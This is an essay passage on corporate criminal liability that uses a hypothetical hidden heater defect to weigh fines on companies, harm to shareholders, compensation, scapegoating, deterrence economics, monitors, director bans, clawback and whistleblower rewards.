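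People who defend fines often reply that all punishment hurts bystanders. A thief's children suffer when he goes to prison, but that doesn't make his sentence unjust. Hasnas answers that a judge regrets the children's suffering and would spare them if she could, whereas the shareholders' loss is the whole point of fining a company. This is partly right, since a fine works by making the company poorer. But a court would presumably prefer to collect the £10 million from the managers who hid the defect, if it could. Shareholders lose money because they own the assets the court can reach, which makes them more like the thief's children than Hasnas allows.

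Another defence of punishing the company is that owners who share the gains from a cover-up should share the losses. Hasnas replies that they should return the gain, as an innocent recipient of stolen property must, but that nobody would jail that recipient for theft. There is also a practical difficulty, because shares change hands. An investor might own part of the heater company while it saves money by not recalling anything, then sell in January, the day before the fatal fire. She keeps her gain, while the buyer, who paid a price that assumed the heater was safe, bears the fine. He is closer to being a victim of the concealment than someone who profited from it.

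Investors also know that courts fine companies, so perhaps they accept the risk when they buy shares. Hasnas says that expecting unjust treatment doesn't make it just, and compares investors with Black diners in the segregated American South, who knew the rules before they entered a restaurant. The comparison is strained, since a pension saver who loses a few pounds isn't treated with contempt and could have put the money elsewhere. But he is right that a foreseeable loss can still be unfair.

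A better reply is that losing money is different from being punished. If a storm wrecks the company's warehouse, its shareholders lose money, but nobody is accusing them of anything. Hasnas seems committed to something similar, since he accepts punitive damages because he thinks they regulate conduct without implying blame. But a shareholder loses as much when the company pays £10 million in punitive damages as when it pays a £10 million criminal fine. If the damages are fair to her, the fine can't be unfair merely because of what it costs her. A court that imposes the fine also condemns the company, but it doesn't condemn her.

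Sepinwall thinks companies deserve no blame but would still let courts punish them to deter wrongdoing. For Sepinwall, harm to shareholders and staff counts against punishment but does not always rule it out, so the size of the harm matters. A fine spread thinly across a million investors is much easier to justify than the loss of 85,000 jobs.

*In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability* (2000) argues that a company has a public identity distinct from its owners, managers and employees, so a community can condemn the company itself, and that civil payments can't do this. A company can call damages the settlement of a dispute, but it can hardly say that about a conviction. The fine need not be large, though. A court could convict the heater company, publish what it had done and fine it £1, and employees and shareholders would then lose only what the bad publicity cost them.

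### Paying the family

The tenant's family has a claim to compensation whatever we decide about punishment. *The Structure of Tort Law, Revisited* (Ewing, 2015) contrasts criminal law with tort law, the part of civil law that deals with injuries. Criminal courts distinguish carefully between what defendants knew, intended and ignored. Tort courts mostly ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, whether the harm was foreseeable and what the victim lost. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a careless person who could have foreseen only a minor injury must still pay for a major one if the victim is unusually fragile.

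The amount a company owes is a poor measure of its fault. If two companies are equally careless and sell equally defective heaters, and one heater kills a tenant while the other scorches a carpet, the companies owe very different sums but seem equally to blame.

Ewing thinks that compensation expresses a kind of responsibility. The court makes whoever did the injury pay, rather than the richest person available or the taxpayer, and Ewing uses List and Pettit's theory to argue that this can be a company. An individualist can also justify making the company pay, since it employed the people who caused the harm and took the profits. Shareholders have no good complaint on either view, because if the company owes a family £500,000 and pays the money out as dividends, it has given away what belongs to the family.

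Compensation alone would probably not stop companies from hiding defects. As Ewing notes, many dangerous acts injure nobody, many victims never sue, and others settle for less than full compensation. The first two households settled without knowing about the engineer's test, and a family that doesn't know its heater was defective won't file a claim.

### Scapegoats

After a scandal, a company has reasons to find a guilty employee, preferably a junior one. Participants in Jago and Pfeffer's experiments punished a company less when they could hold one person responsible. American prosecutors give companies a similar incentive. *Corporate Moral Agency at the Convenience of Ethics and Law* (Caulfield and Laufer, 2019) lists the factors that prosecutors consider before charging a company, including whether it has cooperated in investigating its own people, disciplined or dismissed wrongdoers and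 replaced the managers responsible. These factors are sensible, but senior managers usually control the files and choose the lawyers who investigate. At the heater company, the investigators might well blame the engineer for not going over her manager's head.

A scapegoat may have done something wrong, as the engineer did if she let the matter drop. She becomes a scapegoat if others treat her dismissal as settling the case, as though blaming her made the manager less to blame.

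Senior people can also use the company to avoid personal blame. Caulfield and Laufer cite the business scholar Ian Maitland, who thinks that confusion about whether companies are persons is "an open invitation to abuses", and that insiders are tempted to deepen it for their own advantage. National Semiconductor did something like this when it accepted responsibility as a company and refused to name anyone. A more ordinary example would be a board that approves a £20 million settlement to end an investigation. The shareholders' money would pay for the settlement, and the directors would benefit because it would also end any inquiry into what they knew.

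Under the Justice Department's rules, prosecuting a company is no substitute for prosecuting the guilty people in it. Caulfield and Laufer object that American law treats a company as an agent when that is convenient, and that prosecutors pick whichever factors support what they already want to do. They would be satisfied with a criminal law based on a considered view of whether companies are moral agents, or with one that openly ignored the question.

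If the law did not penalize companies, guilty managers could no longer shelter behind them. But companies would also lose their main reason to hand over evidence against those managers, so the managers would not necessarily be worse off.

### A fine that rewards not looking

Economists who study law usually ask which penalties prevent the most harm for the least money. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argue that we would seldom need to penalise companies if everyone could pay for the damage they did. But employees can rarely pay for a disaster, and the government finds it expensive to catch the ones who break the rules. Their employer can often catch them more cheaply, and a penalty on the company gives it a reason to try.

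Under the usual American rule, a company is liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them. Arlen and Kraakman think this rule works well to encourage preventive measures, such as screening new staff or not basing bonuses on short-run profit, which make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding without making the company more likely to get caught. They think it works badly for audits, investigations and reports to the regulator, because whatever a company finds can lead to its own punishment.

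To illustrate the problem, suppose the fine for hiding a defect is $100 million and the company is deciding whether to set up an internal audit.

| | No audit | Audit | Audit, with a lower fine for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that managers bury a defect | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a buried defect comes to light | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Fine | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million |
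| Expected fine | $4 million | $10 million | $3 million |

The audit halves the chance of concealment, but it raises the company's expected fine from $4 million to $10 million. A company that cares only about money will therefore prefer not to audit, even if the audit is free. If the government cuts the fine to $30 million for a company that reports what it finds, the expected fine with an audit falls to $3 million, and auditing becomes the cheaper option.

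But the company saves only $1 million this way, so it still won't pay for an audit that costs $2 million. If an audit does find a defect, the company must also decide whether to report it. Reporting costs $30 million for certain. The expected cost of keeping quiet is $100 million multiplied by the chance that somebody outside finds out, so keeping quiet is cheaper if that chance is below 30 per cent.

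Cutting the fine to nothing for companies that report would remove most of their reason to prevent concealment. Arlen and Kraakman instead propose high penalties, with reductions for companies that police themselves. Even a company that has done everything required would still pay the harm divided by the chance of detection. Suppose each buried defect does $40 million of harm, and auditing lowers the chance of a buried defect from 40% to 20%. Without an audit, one in ten buried defects comes to light, so the fine should be $400 million. With an audit, half of them do, so it should be $80 million. The expected fine is then $16 million without an audit (40% × 10% × $400 million) and $8 million with one (20% × 50% × $80 million), which equals the expected harm in each case. Auditing therefore saves the company $8 million in expected fines and reduces expected harm by the same amount, so the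 company will pay for any audit that costs less than the harm it prevents.

The calculation works out neatly because we made up the probabilities. In practice nobody knows them, and a court would have to tell a real audit from one that exists only on paper. Critics of the American system complain that prosecutors and judges give generous credit for compliance programmes that have plainly failed. The heater company also could not pay $400 million. If a $20 million fine would bankrupt it, a larger fine would not deter its directors any more.

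A penalty that destroys a company may make things worse. Hamdani and Klement, discussing Arthur Andersen, argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct. One possible reason is that a partner who discovers a colleague's fraud, and expects criminal charges to close the firm, could lose her livelihood by reporting it.

### Why managers need something to lose

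A penalty on the company works only if the company can pass the pressure on to its people. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example of how this can fail. A worker has a 4 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $500,000 of harm if he is careless, and a 1 per cent chance if he is careful. Being careful takes effort he values at $2,000 and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so he ought to be careful. His employer has to pay for any accident, so it wants him to be careful. But it can't watch him, and the most it can do after an accident is withhold his wage, which may not be enough to make him careful.

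The table gives what the worker can expect to be left with, after subtracting the effort of taking care and any expected fine.

| What he loses after an accident | If careful | If careless |
|---|---|---|
| His wage of $32,323 | $30,000 | $31,030 |
| His wage of $33,333 and a $100,000 fine | $30,000 | $28,000 |

An employee who can lose only his wage does better by being careless, but he does better by being careful if the state can also fine him $100,000.

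The fine on the worker benefits his employer. The company has to pay him a little more to make up for the risk, but it has far fewer accidents to pay for, so its cost per unit falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would then reduce the company's liability by the amount the worker pays, which brings the cost down to $37,000. They also argue that raising the company's penalty above the harm it caused is generally pointless, since the company is already doing what it can to control its staff. The main exception is when the company might escape detection, the case Arlen and Kraakman's formula covers. If even a fine that takes everything a person owns is too small, Polinsky and Shavell would consider prison, provided that it doesn't cost society too much.

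In real cases, the harm people do far exceeds what they can pay. In 2021 Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, agreed to pay the company €11.2 million over the diesel fraud, which had cost it more than €30 billion. Insurers agreed to pay another €270 million.

The example doesn't fully fit a hidden defect, because there the company wants the worker to be careful. When managers hide a danger, they and the company may both gain for years. The manager gets his bonus when the heater goes on sale on time, and he may have changed jobs or retired by the time someone dies. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that some corporate crimes are more common where pay depends heavily on short-run profit. A personal penalty can still reach the manager after he changes jobs, but a fine on his old employer can't. Steinbuch (2007), in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate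 Behavior*, argues that putting all the liability on the company is inefficient when people knowingly or recklessly sell an excessively dangerous product.

Companies often repay their managers' legal costs and fines. Polinsky and Shavell would allow this, and insurance too, so long as the penalties on the company and the employee together equal the harm. That makes sense for accidents. But if the heater company promises in advance to cover any fine, its manager again has nothing to lose by closing the file. The company can't serve a prison sentence for him, which is a good reason to keep prison available for deliberate concealment.

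Most of this reasoning assumes that people weigh what they stand to gain and lose. Arlen and Kornhauser's *Battle for our Souls* (2022) starts from psychological evidence that people also care about others, decide most things by intuition and respond to social condemnation. It concludes that both companies and individuals should be liable, and that company liability is vital if the law is to influence individuals by expressing disapproval. Gioia's account of the Pinto suggests a possible reason. The threat of prison wouldn't have deterred a man who hardly noticed that there was a moral question, but an employer with more to lose might have trained him to notice. This argument about how people are likely to behave would need evidence from real companies to confirm it.

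### When the threat makes people hide

Personal penalties can also encourage concealment. Suppose a designer chooses the faulty connector through an honest mistake and discovers it a month later. If he will go to prison even if he reports the mistake, he has a reason to stay silent, because he might not be caught. A longer prison term gives him more reason to do so.

Polinsky and Shavell also worry that employees who fear a court will wrongly find them careless may take far too much care or avoid useful work. They would make companies pay for all the harm they cause, but punish employees only for falling below a set standard of care. If courts applied that standard accurately, careful employees would have no reason to fear punishment. The threat of prison would then do society little harm, because people would meet the standard and few would be imprisoned.

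American aviation encourages people to admit mistakes. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own errors to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise an accidental violation that the pilot reported within ten days. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations or crimes. A similar rule for products would impose little or no penalty for choosing a bad connector, but a heavy one for hiding the defect.

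The harder case is someone who has already hidden a defect for six months and now wants to stop. If the penalty for six months' silence is the same as for six years', he gains nothing by speaking today. A reduced sentence would give him a reason to confess and might save the next household, but it would be less than he deserves. A legislature that wants to prevent deaths will sometimes have to accept that, as prosecutors do when they offer leniency in exchange for testimony.

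### Do companies respond to penalties?

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of attempts to deter corporate crime, which provided 80 estimates of their effect. It compared laws, punishments, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and even that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures worked better. The paper likens a mixed approach to programmes against gang violence and to *responsive regulation*, the criminologist John Braithwaite's strategy in which regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher measures if a company won't cooperate.

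This evidence against punishment is weaker than it sounds. Schell-Busey and colleagues say that researchers need to define corporate crime more clearly and consistently, and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has low confidence in theirs. Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised their diligence but noted that most of the tests had limitations.

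Hidden crimes are also hard to measure. In the invented audit example, the audit reduced the number of buried defects from 40 to 20 in every hundred cases, but the number discovered rose from 4 to 10. A researcher who counted only the discovered cases would wrongly conclude that audits cause concealment.

Experiments and near-experiments on workplace safety avoid some of these difficulties. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that Californian workplaces inspected at random had 9.4 per cent fewer injuries afterwards than similar workplaces that weren't inspected. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared fines just above and just below the amount at which the American workplace safety agency issued a press release. He found that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry about as much as 210 inspections would have.

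These results may not carry over to hidden defects, because an inspector can see an unguarded saw, but a hidden defect is meant to be hard to see. They do suggest that the chance of discovery matters and that publicity can deter without a large fine. Criminal cases over hidden defects are too rare to show whether jailing managers prevents future defects from being hidden.

In *Regulation Enables*, Williams (2018) suggests why fines might disappoint. Many companies seem to treat them as a cost of doing business and pay without accepting the rule they broke. Accused companies often obscure the facts and make accusations in return, and powerful ones may evade the penalty, pass it on to others or hide their next offence better. Rewards have a similar weakness, because a company that doesn't accept the rule will do the minimum or only pretend to comply. Williams thinks good regulation can help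 companies act as they say they want to. A heater company whose rivals all have to fit the better connector can spend the extra £2 without losing customers.

### Between a fine and a prison sentence

Prosecutors can make a company accept an outside *monitor*, as they did with GM. The monitor, usually a lawyer, reads files, interviews staff and reports to the prosecutors on whether the company is reforming. A monitor suits the version of the heater story in which a clerk files the report under the old toaster rule, because a monitor might find the rule, while punishing people would leave it in place. Appointing one also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the company deserves blame, so Hasnas could accept it as a form of regulation. But the company pays the monitor, the reports often stay confidential, and a monitor who checks that the right forms exist may not notice that nobody reads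 them.

Courts and regulators can also ban individuals. A British court can disqualify someone from being a company director for up to 15 years. In 2007 three executives of the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty, under the rule from Park's case, to offences over the company's false promotion of the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids. They paid $34.5 million between them without admitting they had known of the false claims. The US health department then barred them from federal health programmes for 20 years, later reduced to 12. A ban costs shareholders almost nothing and suits someone like the chief executive who kept the toaster rule, since whatever he deserves, he was bad at finding out about danger, but it has little effect on a manager who was about to retire.

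*Clawback* means taking back pay that someone has already received. It addresses the complaint that a fine falls on the wrong people, because the money comes from those who profited. The usual American rule, in force since late 2023, requires companies listed on a stock exchange to recover executives' bonuses if they were based on accounts that later needed correcting, but a hidden defect doesn't trigger it by itself. In 2023 the Justice Department also began a pilot program that reduced a company's fine by the amount the company clawed back from wrongdoers.

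Clawback by itself is a weak deterrent. If the heater company's manager gets a £50,000 bonus for launching on time, and there is a one in ten chance that anyone discovers he hid the defect, he would lose £5,000 on average and keep £45,000. The penalty would have to be more than ten times the bonus for him to lose money on average, and he may not have that much.

Rewards for whistleblowers instead raise the chance that a defect is discovered. In 2015, after the GM recalls, Congress passed a law under which car industry employees who report a serious safety problem can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, if these exceed $1 million. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. That is enough to make up for the loss of a career, which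 is the main worry of both De George's critics and his defenders.

Arlen and Kraakman warn against paying companies to report their own employees, because a company could profit first from the misconduct and then from reporting it. Rewards for individuals create a similar but smaller risk. The award grows with the penalty, and the penalty tends to grow with the harm, so an engineer who waited for a fourth fire might collect more than one who reported the first. Regulators can reduce this risk by cutting the award for anyone who delays.

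Rewards also change the company's decision after an audit has found a hidden defect. In the invented example, silence is cheaper than reporting only if the defect has at least a 70 per cent chance of staying secret. If six people worked on the audit and any of them could collect millions of dollars by going to the regulator, few directors would risk staying silent.
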